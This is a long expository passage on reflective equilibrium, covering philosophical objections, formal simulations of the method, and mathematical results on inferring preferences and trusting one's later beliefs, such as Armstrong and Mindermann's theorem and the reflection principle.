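One example is the gambler's fallacy. A man watches a fair coin land heads five times and feels sure that tails is due. He thinks the same way about dice and roulette wheels, and when asked for a general rule, he says that the longer it has been since an outcome came up, the more likely it is to come up next. His rule and his judgments fit each other, so on Goodman's account both are justified. But the chance of tails on the next toss is still one half. If he thinks it is two thirds, he will consider it fair to risk two pounds to win one, and he will lose an average of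 50 pence each time he takes that bet.

Stich and Nisbett conclude that something is seriously wrong with Goodman's account of justification. Stich later argued in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that appealing to reflective equilibrium can't settle which of several ways of thinking people should use.

Beisbart and Brun reply that the gambler is only in narrow equilibrium. Probability theory is an obvious background theory, and if he is justified in accepting it, he has to give up his rule. Many people have corrected themselves in this way. Beisbart and Brun add that justification does not guarantee truth, so a person who has never learned probability theory might be justified in believing something false.

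That reply assumes that a good argument will change the gambler's mind. McPherson doubts that it always will. When he was a teenager, a friend clearly explained to him the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. McPherson refused to believe it and lost money betting against it. He evidently accepts the answer now, but some people may never accept such an explanation, and bad arguments can be persuasive too. So what someone would believe after hearing every argument depends partly on which arguments persuade them.

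One could instead define the equilibrium by what it would be *reasonable* for the gambler to accept, which would rule out his fallacy. McPherson objects that almost everyone would agree to start with reasonable judgments and revise them reasonably, because this method leaves open what is reasonable. Someone would still have to specify what counts as reasonable, and the gambler would do it badly.

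McPherson also imagines a woman called Hapless, who believes that suffering doesn't matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday. She could make her views more coherent by her own standards, or she could switch, for no reason that makes sense to her, to views that other people recognize as better. Only the first change would seem to her like an improvement. Anyone who thinks that her good depends on what she would accept on reflection has to take her judgment seriously, even if reflection leads her to schedule an operation without anesthetic for next Tuesday.

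### Different people, different equilibria

Hare and Singer objected soon after Rawls's book appeared that people with different starting judgments can reach different equilibria. Kelly and McGrath return to the problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), where they distinguish convergence between people from convergence within one person. They also consider someone who starts with the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required. If this person held the judgment firmly enough, they might adjust all their other beliefs to fit it, and so reach a very different equilibrium from most people's.

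Different end points need not be a problem in themselves, and Beisbart and Brun cite Kelly and McGrath as agreeing. For example, two detectives with different evidence can be justified in suspecting different people. The random killer's equilibrium seems wrong because of its content. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, says that we need not accept someone's conclusions as justified merely because they searched for equilibrium conscientiously. We can trace where their reasoning departed from ours and ask who made the better decision at that point. This is sensible advice, but anyone who follows it, including the random killer, will judge those decisions by their own standards.

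Folke Tersman hopes to limit these differences before they develop. He proposes that we should stop using a judgment as a starting point when people as competent as we are disagree with it (described in Brun, Betz and Beisbart, *Reflective equilibrium*, 2025). Tersman admits that with fewer judgments to fit, a person is more likely to find several principles that fit them equally well.

Disagreement between people matters most to someone looking for a morality that everyone should share. Someone who only wants to know their own idealized preferences never had much reason to expect everyone's to be the same, so disagreement matters much less to them. They would have a more serious problem if they found that they had several equilibria of their own.

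### One person, two equilibria

The woman who thought about lying could easily have reached different conclusions. Suppose that whenever a judgment conflicts with her principle, she gives up the judgment if the principle already fits three others, and otherwise changes the principle. She starts with the kindness principle and considers her brother, the scarf, the wife and then the doctor. When she reaches the wife, the kindness principle fits only two judgments, so she replaces it with the consent principle. When she reaches the doctor, the consent principle fits three, so she decides that the doctor did wrong.

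Now suppose she considers the doctor before the wife. The kindness principle fits her judgment about the doctor, so it now fits three of her judgments. When she reaches the wife, she keeps the principle and decides that the wife did nothing wrong. She started from the same four judgments and followed the same rule, but she now approves of lying to people to spare them pain.

She might also have had no rule for deciding what to revise. When her judgment about the wife's case conflicted with the kindness principle, she could have revised either one, and her choice could have determined which result she reached.

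She could go back and try the cases in a different order. Four judgments can be ordered in only 24 ways, but twenty can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and checking a million orders a second would take roughly 77,000 years. Daniel Bonevac argued in 2004 that people with limited resources have to choose an order without knowing where the others lead. McPherson cites Bonevac's work for the further point that, in formal models, ways of revising beliefs that avoid path dependence usually have other objectionable features.

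Even checking every order might not settle the choice between the woman's two equilibria, since each keeps three of her four judgments and contains one simple principle. A background theory about people's right to run their own lives might favor the consent principle, but one about the importance of preventing suffering might favor the kindness principle.

McPherson concludes that there is probably no single set of principles a person would accept in wide equilibrium. There may only be facts about what they would accept if they reached it by a particular route. He thinks it very plausible that different routes would not even lead to similar theories, partly because experiments have found that the order in which people consider thought experiments changes their answers.

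The example and the experiments show that order can matter, but not how often it would still matter after a person had considered every reasonable argument, including arguments about the effects of order. Someone who knows about those effects can try to correct for them, although this is difficult if neither order is the distorted one. In simulations by Andreas Freivogel, which Brun and colleagues summarize, one agent's different routes often led to the same result, but not always. McPherson's argument gives good reason to doubt that each person has exactly one equilibrium, but his further claim that the various equilibria would have little in common is much less secure.

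Rawls had already conceded that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person. Beisbart and Brun think defenders should stop expecting one, because every theory of justification has to allow for ties and for people's limited abilities. For example, physicists have several rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better than the others in some respects. Nobody thinks a new theory of justification would show which one to accept.

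This is a good defense of the method as a way of justifying beliefs. Beisbart and Brun want the method to provide the justification people need to understand a subject, and they do not claim that it reliably leads to the truth. But if a person's good is whatever they would want in equilibrium, part of that good is undefined when they could reach two equilibria in which they want different things. The woman's reflection settles what she should think of her brother and the scarf, because she would hold the same view of them in either equilibrium, but it does not settle whether she should want her own doctor to lie to her.

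### Knowing an equilibrium before reaching it

Nobody has observed a person in wide reflective equilibrium about ethics, so nobody can learn what it is like from examples. Beisbart and Brun suggest that logicians and mathematicians may have reached equilibrium on the elementary parts of their subjects. For harder subjects, they treat equilibrium as an ideal that people can approach, since a set of beliefs can fit together more or less well.

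Copying an ideal is not always the best way to approach it. McPherson compares someone who imitates a perfect reasoner to an average chess player who tries to consider every possible continuation. A player with unlimited computing power could play perfectly that way, but the average player would do much worse than usual. Similarly, someone who tries to weigh every moral theory at once may end up more confused than someone who thinks carefully about three or four cases. Beisbart and Brun acknowledge that philosophers have hardly studied whether each step of the process brings a person closer to equilibrium.

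A person also can't tell how close they are to wide equilibrium from how settled they feel. The woman's beliefs about lying fitted together after two rounds, but she had not yet considered what happens to other patients once they learn that doctors lie. To predict her wide equilibrium, she would have to know how she would respond to arguments she has not heard, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

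She can still find out something about it. If she starts over, this time with the doctor, and reaches a different conclusion about him, she learns that her opinion depends on where she starts and that she should hold it less firmly. If her opinion of her brother survives every order she tries and every objection her friends can think of, she has some evidence that it would survive further reflection. The evidence is weaker if her friends all think as she does.

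Michael Schmidt proposes a less demanding definition of the method. According to Brun and colleagues, a person who follows his version starts from their current beliefs, is prepared to revise any of them, considers them as a whole, and looks for the most plausible system they can find with the time and resources they have. A bounded reasoner can do this, and can have good reason to think they have done it. But the result depends on how much time they had, so the woman may reach a different conclusion after a weekend's thought than she would after a year.

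## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers can have a simulated person think about lying at length, erase their memory of it, and start them again with a different case, which is impossible with a real person. To do this, they must first turn reflective equilibrium into rules that a computer can follow. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) sets out such rules, and most later simulations use some version of them.

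### Rules for adjusting judgments and principles

The model needs a fixed list of sentences about a topic, with the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. One argument might lead from "Lying is always wrong" to "The doctor did wrong." The simulated person, or *agent*, has two sets of sentences from the list:

- *Commitments*, written C, are the sentences the agent accepts. The agent never accepts a sentence together with its negation, but its commitments can conflict in less obvious ways that only the arguments bring out.
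- A *theory*, written T, is a set of principles meant to systematize the commitments. It has to be consistent with all the arguments.

The agent starts with some initial commitments, C<sub>0</sub>. It looks through every consistent theory and adopts the one that scores highest with those commitments. Then it holds the theory fixed, looks through every possible set of commitments, and adopts the set that scores highest with the theory. It alternates between these steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for the highest score, it keeps its current one if that is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random.

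The score is

Z(C, T | C<sub>0</sub>) = α<sub>A</sub>·A(C, T) + α<sub>S</sub>·S(T) + α<sub>F</sub>·F(C | C<sub>0</sub>).

*Account*, A, measures how well the commitments match what the theory implies. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls a little when the theory implies something the agent hasn't accepted. *Systematicity*, S, is high when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness*, F, measures how fully the agent has kept its initial commitments, and adding new ones doesn't lower it. Each measure has a maximum of 1. The three weights α add up to 1 and determine how much each measure counts.

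An agent that follows these rules can do things that no bounded reasoner can. It knows all the arguments from the start, sees everything a theory implies, and compares every option at each step. Its main limit is that it can't change its theory and its commitments at the same time.

### Giving up a judgment about the trolley

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences:

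1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a large man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. The agent starts committed to sentences 1, 2 and 3. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

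The agent first looks for a theory. It could adopt its three judgments as three separate principles, which would fit the judgments almost perfectly but would not be very systematic. That theory scores 0.909. Sentence 4 alone scores 0.942, because it covers two of the judgments with a single principle, which outweighs its conflict with the third. No other theory scores higher, so the agent adopts sentence 4.

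The agent then reconsiders its commitments. If it accepted sentence 4 and still thought the bystander may divert the trolley, it would score 0.966. Instead, it reverses that judgment and now believes that the bystander must let the five workmen die. Its commitments then match its theory exactly, and the score rises to 0.994 despite the loss of faithfulness. After this, neither step changes anything.

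The answer changes under the weights Freivogel used in some of his other simulations, which were 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness. The three separate principles then score 0.972 and sentence 4 scores only 0.951, so the agent keeps all three of its judgments and rejects sentence 4. It starts with the same judgments and arguments as before, but it reaches the opposite view of the bystander because systematicity counts for less.

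Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to choose the weights. They suggest that the method itself might require particular weights, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each person might set their own. The last option is the most natural for someone working out their own idealized preferences, but it brings back the problem of the tough man who designed his own ideal self, because a person who is too fond of neat principles would choose weights that favor neat principles.

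The model also treats every commitment as equally firm. An agent certain of its judgment about the bystander would give it up as readily as an agent only slightly inclined to accept it. Beisbart and colleagues say that different degrees of commitment would be straightforward to add, and that they left them out to keep the model simple.

### Three ways to have finished

An agent that has stopped changing its mind is at a *fixed point*. It is at a *global optimum* if no other combination of commitments and theory would score higher. A fixed point can fail to be a global optimum because the agent changes its commitments and theory one at a time, and a better position might require changing both together. A *full equilibrium* is a global optimum in which the agent accepts everything its theory implies and nothing else. The agent in the trolley example reached all three.

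Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process never lowers the score and always ends. They ran 500 simulations from random starting points, all with the same set of arguments. The fixed point was a global optimum in 95 percent of them, and 75 percent of those optima were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 percent and 65 percent.

There can be more than one global optimum. In one example, an agent has five judgments and can choose between two principles. One principle implies the first three judgments and contradicts the fourth, while the other implies the last three and contradicts the second. The two principles do equally well, so the agent chooses one at random and then gives up any judgment that doesn't fit it.

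### How often one starting point has one result

To find out how common such cases are, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences represented by meaningless letters. He gave each set two random starting points, 26,000 in all, and followed every branch when options tied.

He counted only full equilibria, arguing that critics can't fairly blame the method for end points that are not justified by its own standards. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77 percent) led to exactly one.

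That figure probably overstates how often a person's reflection has only one possible result. In this model, an agent can take different routes only when two options have tied scores. It never has to choose an order in which to consider its judgments, so Daniel Bonevac's worry about that choice doesn't arise. The count also excludes nearly half the starting points, although a person who started from one of them would still have ended up believing something. Freivogel himself expects more ties on real topics, which involve many more than seven sentences. But ties might be rarer if agents held some judgments more firmly than others.

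Two agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, and the two agents shared the same equilibrium in 648 of those pairs, or 27 percent.

### Whether reflection brings people closer

To measure partial agreement, Freivogel called two agents *compatible* if they could combine their commitments without contradiction. Of the pairs he compared, 7 percent were compatible at the start and 31 percent at the end.

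Some of this gain probably comes from each agent making its own views consistent. Many of the random starting points were internally inconsistent, and an agent with inconsistent commitments can't be compatible with anyone. Freivogel also measured similarity sentence by sentence, on a scale where 1 means that two agents have identical commitments. Average similarity rose less, from 0.46 to 0.57.

Of the pairs of agents that were compatible at the start, 17 percent were incompatible after reflection. This happened when any theory that covered both agents' commitments would have been clumsy. Each agent chose a neater theory that suited its own commitments, and the two theories contradicted each other.

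Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | One starting point, one result | Two starting points, same result | Compatible at start → end | Typical number of different results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
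| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

The last column comes from separate simulations in which Freivogel tried every possible starting point. Agents generally agreed more when systematicity had more weight. He suggests that this is because few theories are both simple and rich in consequences, so agents who insist on such theories have less room to differ. He thinks critics of reflective equilibrium have underrated this. But all the agents in a simulation had the same weights, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared preference for simplicity.

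### Whether anything goes

Some critics suspect that reflective equilibrium could justify almost any view from the right starting point. To test this, Freivogel ran the model on 30 sets of arguments from every possible starting point. An agent can accept, reject or have no opinion on each of seven sentences, which gives 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 combinations, or 2,186 starting points once the one with no opinions is excluded.

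With a typical set of arguments, 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria. The method therefore eliminates most combinations of views, but it did not eliminate any single view. In all 30 sets of arguments, each of the seven sentences was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. However, only 8 of 30,879 individual starting points led to equilibria that together included every sentence and its negation.

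These results give little reason to hope that coherence alone would correct Kelly and McGrath's imaginary believer in random killing. For every judgment in the simulations, there was some starting point from which an agent could reach it and be in full equilibrium. But Freivogel included every possible starting point, and real people may all start from a small region that leads to only a few of the 22. He also points out that people may reopen the question when they discover that others have reached the opposite conclusion, whereas his agents never learn that other agents exist.

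### Agents who meet one case at a time

Freivogel's agents can consider every sentence from the start, whereas people usually think of new cases as they go along. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model that includes this limit.

In their model, a case consists of the answers to five yes-or-no questions, so there are 32 possible cases. For a lie, the questions might include whether it spared someone pain and whether the liar gained from it. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how many answers may differ before the rule no longer covers a case. The agent also has intuitions about some of the cases. If an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can respond in four ways:

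- suppress the intuition and do what the rule requires
- put the case aside and come back to it later, by which time the intuition has gone
- change the central case
- change the tolerance

The agent never reconsiders a case it has accepted or rejected, and any later change to its rule must be consistent with that decision. It reaches equilibrium when it has classified all 32 cases in line with its rule.

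Two agents can reach different judgments even if they start with the same rule and the same intuitions and consider the same cases in the same order. Suppose two women both accept lies of type YYYYY, their central case, and any lie that differs from it in one answer. They come across a lie of type NNYYY, which differs in two answers, and both feel that it is acceptable. The first woman raises her tolerance to two answers. The second keeps her tolerance at one and moves her central case to NYYYY, which differs from the new lie in only one answer. Next they consider YYYNN, about which neither has any intuition. The first woman accepts it because it differs from her central case in two answers, and the second rejects it because it differs from hers in three.

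Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents had little in common, a group reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Giving all the agents the same starting rule helped them converge much more. On average, groups that started with different rules never converged as much as even the worst groups that started with the same one.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter then gave the agents the same starting rule, order of cases, proportion of cases with intuitions, habits in responding to conflict, and ranking of which questions matter most. Groups whose members mostly stuck to one way of changing their rules then often reached few equilibria, and sometimes only one. Even these groups could still split, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people would hardly ever have so much in common.

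Having more intuitions made the agents diverge more, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule is another occasion on which two agents may respond differently. This is surprising if intuitions are seen as evidence, since more evidence should bring people together. The researchers also tried making the intuitions follow a pattern, so that every case that seemed acceptable had a certain feature. This helped only when agents had intuitions on about a tenth of the cases or fewer. Agents who preferred to change their tolerance rather than their central case diverged less, but some became so strict that they accepted no cases.

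Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied agreement between people, but their results also bear on a single person. Ten agents with the same rule, intuitions and habits are much like one person who reflects on ten occasions. The agents reached different end points, which supports McPherson's doubt that each person has exactly one equilibrium.

People may diverge less than the agents in the model do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that they made equilibrium as easy to reach as they could, so real people should find it harder to agree than their agents did. That seems right about most of their simplifications. But they also forbade agents to reopen a case, which makes it easier for each agent to finish and harder for two agents to recover from an early difference. The second woman can never go back to NNYYY and consider whether she should have raised her tolerance instead. Real people reopen old cases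 and talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that agents who talked would converge much faster, but they did not test this.

### Changing one sentence at a time

Real people also can't compare every possible set of commitments, since just 20 sentences allow about 3.5 billion. In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2024) adapted the model of Beisbart and colleagues so that the agent considers changing its position on only one sentence at each step, which leaves 40 options. Lohse cites a study by Sebastian Flick that found this narrower search about as good as the full one, but only when each argument has a single premise. If an argument has two premises, the agent may have to change its position on two sentences at once before it sees any improvement.

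Lohse used these limited agents to study whether citizens with different moral outlooks could each have good reason to accept the same conception of justice, a question from Rawls's later work. Rawls assumed that each outlook would have to support the conception. Lohse ran 70,000 simulations with four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgments and one conception of justice. About 75 percent of the agents came to accept the conception when all four doctrines implied it, and none did when no doctrine had any connection with it.

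This fits Rawls's assumption, but the design of the study makes the second result almost inevitable. The agents started with no political opinions, so they could accept the conception only through one of the doctrines. Lohse recognizes this and suggests giving the agents some initial political judgments. A person with firm views about voting or free speech might accept a conception of justice because it fits those views, whatever their religion.

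Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested how much such changes to the rules matter by comparing the full search with the one-sentence search and trying two formulas for turning mismatches into scores, on topics with six to nine sentences. Agents using the full search usually ended up at a global optimum. Those using the one-sentence search did so less often, especially on larger topics, although with one of the formulas they did about as well when systematicity had more weight than account. All the versions were good at removing inconsistencies, but they reached full equilibria fairly rarely. In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean decline to say which version is best because the results depend heavily on the weights, the arguments and the starting points.

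They also proved a result about the simpler formula, in which the score falls in direct proportion to the mismatch. If faithfulness has even slightly more weight than account, an agent at a global optimum keeps all its initial commitments. If account has slightly more weight, the agent's commitments match its theory perfectly, no matter how many initial commitments it had to give up. A tiny change in the weights can therefore determine whether reflection can overturn any initial commitments.

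The topics in all these studies are very small. A philosopher who reconstructed one well-known article about trolley cases needed 25 sentences. With that many sentences, an agent using the full search would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments at each step. The one-sentence search could handle a topic of this size, but nobody could check whether it had found the best position. Similarly, a person may find that no single change of mind would improve their views, but still not know whether a larger change would.

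### Later work

In his dissertation, *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel (2023) also used the model to examine Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles a person's prejudices. Agents improved on their initial views more than deliberately conservative rivals did, but only with some weights, mostly ones that favored account and systematicity over faithfulness. Brandt's complaint therefore applies to only some versions of the method.

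More recent work has added randomness to the process and applied similar ideas to language models. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops a version of reflective equilibrium that runs on these models, and it links greater coherence to more accurate and truthful answers. Researchers can measure accuracy on questions whose answers they already know, but the simulated agents in the earlier studies had no right answers to find. Their scores measured only how well their views fitted together and how much of their starting point they had kept.

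## Mathematical results on inferring, predicting and trusting one's later preferences

Unlike a simulation, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Several proofs bear on whether people can work out what they or others want, and on whether they should trust their future selves. Most are short, and the hard question is usually whether their assumptions hold for people.

### A toy example of path dependence

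This model is invented, and real people are more complicated. Suppose a woman gives liberty a weight *w* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that only liberty matters and 0 means that only equality does. Argument *f* moves her halfway from her present weight to 1, and argument *g* moves her halfway to 0:

f(w) = 0.5w + 0.5

g(w) = 0.5w

She starts at 0.5. If she hears *f* and then *g*, she moves to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she hears *g* first, she moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625. She has heard the same two arguments either way, but she ends up favoring equality in one case and liberty in the other.

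Going over the arguments again doesn't help. If she keeps alternating between them, her weight approaches 1/3 after each *g* and 2/3 after each *f*. Her starting weight matters less and less, because each argument halves the distance between any two starting points. After the same sequence of ten arguments, someone who began at 0 and someone who began at 1 would differ by less than 0.001. Their shared answer would depend on which argument they heard last, though they might take their agreement as a sign that they had discovered something.

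By contrast, Bayesian updating on fixed evidence doesn't depend on the order in which the evidence is presented or how often it is repeated. Suppose a juror starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 1. A witness's evidence multiplies the odds by 3, and an alibi halves them. The odds end at 1.5 to 1 in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The juror also counts the alibi only once, however often the lawyer repeats it.

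Real arguments presumably lose force with repetition too. If each argument the woman hears has half the force of the one before, she settles at about 0.58 when *f* comes first and 0.42 when *g* does. But if the first argument moves her 1/2 of the way, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on, she settles at 0.5 in either order. So even in this simple model, whether the order affects where she settles depends on how fast arguments lose force, and she would have to know that to predict her own conclusion.

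### Telling preferences from mistakes

An idealization procedure that removes a person's reasoning flaws and keeps their values has to tell the two apart. Economists and computer scientists face a version of this problem when they try to infer what people want from what they do. Computer scientists call this task *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods used in both fields. Researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips.

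Real mistakes are often systematic. A student might start a paper a month early, expect it to take two weeks, and miss the deadline. Most of us would say she underestimated the work, but her behavior alone would also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity exists for any behavior. They describe a person by a *reward function*, R, and a *planner*, p. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases, and turns the reward function into behavior, π, so that p(R) = π. They showed that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. To prove this, they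 chose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior in question.

Suppose Fred asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. His request fits all of these descriptions:

- He wants the diamond and is wrong about where it is.
- He wants exactly what he asks for and chooses perfectly.
- He wants the opposite of what he asks for and chooses as badly as possible.
- He wants nothing and says "box A" out of habit.

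Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't settle what he wants. He then asks for box B, but someone could still insist that he wants box A when uninformed and box B when informed. Further observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already allow the observer to know what the person would do in every possible situation. A helper who knows only Fred's behavior also can't rule out doing badly in practice. Whatever the helper does, some reward function fits Fred's behavior and makes the helper's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

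Preferring the simplest description doesn't rule out the last three, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct description has to generate Fred's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than that behavior. The last three add almost nothing to the behavior, so they are among the simplest correct descriptions. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't even distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposites.

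Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This seems plausible, but the result about opposites is a serious problem even without it.

### Assumptions that escape the theorem

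People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behavior alone. They call them *normative assumptions*.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested some assumptions of this kind. They simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, which moved around small grids toward squares they wanted to reach. A program then had to infer the agents' goals from their movements. An agent that pursues a goal moves exactly like one that minimizes the opposite goal, so assuming that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks wasn't enough to identify its goal. The researchers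 therefore tried two additions. In one version the program started from the assumption that agents plan almost perfectly, and in the other it learned how they plan from tasks where it already knew their goals.

| What the program assumed | Share of the possible reward earned by acting on the inferred goals |
|---|---|
| Agents plan perfectly, with no correction for bias | 67% |
| Agents plan well apart from random slips | 80% |
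| Agents plan almost perfectly, and the program learns their biases | 86% |
| The program knows the agents' goals in some tasks | 90% |
| Agents plan in the same way on every task, and nothing else | 3% |

The last row is roughly what one would expect from the theorem. Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the program that learned them could plan only approximately. When the agents did plan perfectly, an exact planning model earned 98 percent, while the learned models earned about 87 percent.

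The version with known goals resembles what a person might do with their own preferences. Fred could study his mistakes in cases like the boxes, where he knows what he wanted, and then correct for similar mistakes elsewhere. This works only if he makes the same mistakes elsewhere, which Shah and colleagues call a very strong assumption even for their grids, since people probably have different habits of thought for different tasks. The assumption is much stronger if Fred wants to use what he learned from choosing boxes to decide what kind of person to be.

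Other results are mixed on how much a good model of human reasoning would help in inferring preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a tiny error in modeling how someone reasons can cause a large error in inferring what they want. The proof relies on a contrived case, though, and in the paper's experiments the inferred preferences became steadily more accurate as the model of the person did.

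Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they take the $100 rather than wait one more day. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that when agents discount the future in this way, their behavior doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action, even for an observer who knows how they discount.

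Inference can still work well on a narrow problem. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption that people choose fairly well is reasonable for travelers, who usually know roughly what they are doing and want to arrive, but much less reasonable for someone who has never thought about the question at issue.

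A person might hope to get around the theorem by introspection, since they can observe more than their own behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give a supporting example. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. She calls either way, but anyone who could follow the steps of her reasoning would know whether she wanted to win or lose.

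Alice presumably knows too. But people don't always know their own reasons, as when Fred said he wanted to kill Steve because Steve hurts people. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So introspection provides extra evidence, but a person still has to decide how much to trust it.

### Trusting a later self's beliefs

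Instead of trying to correct their own mistakes now, a person could defer to a later self who has thought for longer. Philosophers have a well-known principle about when to do this with beliefs. Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, from 1984, requires that

P<sub>now</sub>(A | P<sub>later</sub>(A) = q) = q.

Here P<sub>now</sub>(A) is the probability a person gives to A today, and P<sub>later</sub>(A) is the probability they will give it at a later time. If a woman learned only that she would be 90 percent sure tomorrow of rain at the weekend, she should be 90 percent sure of it today. The principle applies only when she gives a probability above zero to being 90 percent sure tomorrow, as *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) specifies.

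It follows that her belief today should be the average of the beliefs she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) gives this as

P<sub>now</sub>(A) = Σ q<sub>i</sub> · P<sub>now</sub>(P<sub>later</sub>(A) = q<sub>i</sub>).

If she thinks that tomorrow she is equally likely to be 90 percent or 30 percent sure of rain, she should be 60 percent sure today. If she is only 40 percent sure, her beliefs are incoherent, and she could change either her belief about the rain or her forecast of tomorrow's belief. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) stresses that the principle is a test of coherence and doesn't specify how to pass it.

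The principle has exceptions. A man who had eggs for breakfast is certain of it now. In a year he will have forgotten and may think it only 20 percent likely, but that gives him no reason to doubt it today. A guest who knows that after five drinks he will be sure he is fit to drive should not conclude, when he arrives at the party, that he will be. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* describes conditions that rule out such cases: the principle holds for someone who changes their beliefs only by taking in new evidence, forgets nothing and always knows what time it is.

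A later self can also be worth trusting without being perfect. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues point out that many experts are unsure how reliable they are, and that principles like van Fraassen's become inconsistent when applied to such experts. A popular repair is too weak, because it lets a person defer to an expert they expect to be worse than useless. Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring to base any decision on that person's opinions rather than one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to always expecting that person's estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

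*Local trust*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the idea with an overconfident forecaster. In a similar case, a man's friend will say that the chance of rain is 0, 75 or 100 percent, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. She is always right when she is certain, but when she says 75 percent, it rains only 70 percent of the time. The man therefore shouldn't always adopt her stated probability, so the reflection principle fails.

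Now someone offers him a bet that costs 72 pence and pays a pound if it rains. He thinks rain is 54 percent likely, so on his own he would refuse. If he lets his friend decide, she will take the bet whenever she says 75 or 100 percent. It rains on 90 percent of those occasions, so he gains an average of 18 pence per bet, even though she sometimes takes a bet she should have refused. Whatever the price, he never expects to do worse by letting her decide.

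### Limited reasoners who trust themselves

In these examples, the later self has seen more of the world. A person who only thinks for longer is a different case, because ordinary probability theory treats them as already knowing everything that follows from their beliefs.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a reasoner without this ability, called a *logical inductor*. They treat its probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical claim pays a dollar if the claim is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. If the reasoner kept pricing a recognizable kind of true claim at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make money forever. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking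 only a limited loss. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer account of the same work, gives an algorithm that meets this condition.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's present probability for a claim comes to match the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. This alone doesn't amount to trust. A reasoner could give a claim a 50 percent chance and be certain that it will later find out the truth and then believe the opposite. Its average expected belief would still be 50 percent. A further theorem, on *self-trust*, rules this out. It shows roughly that

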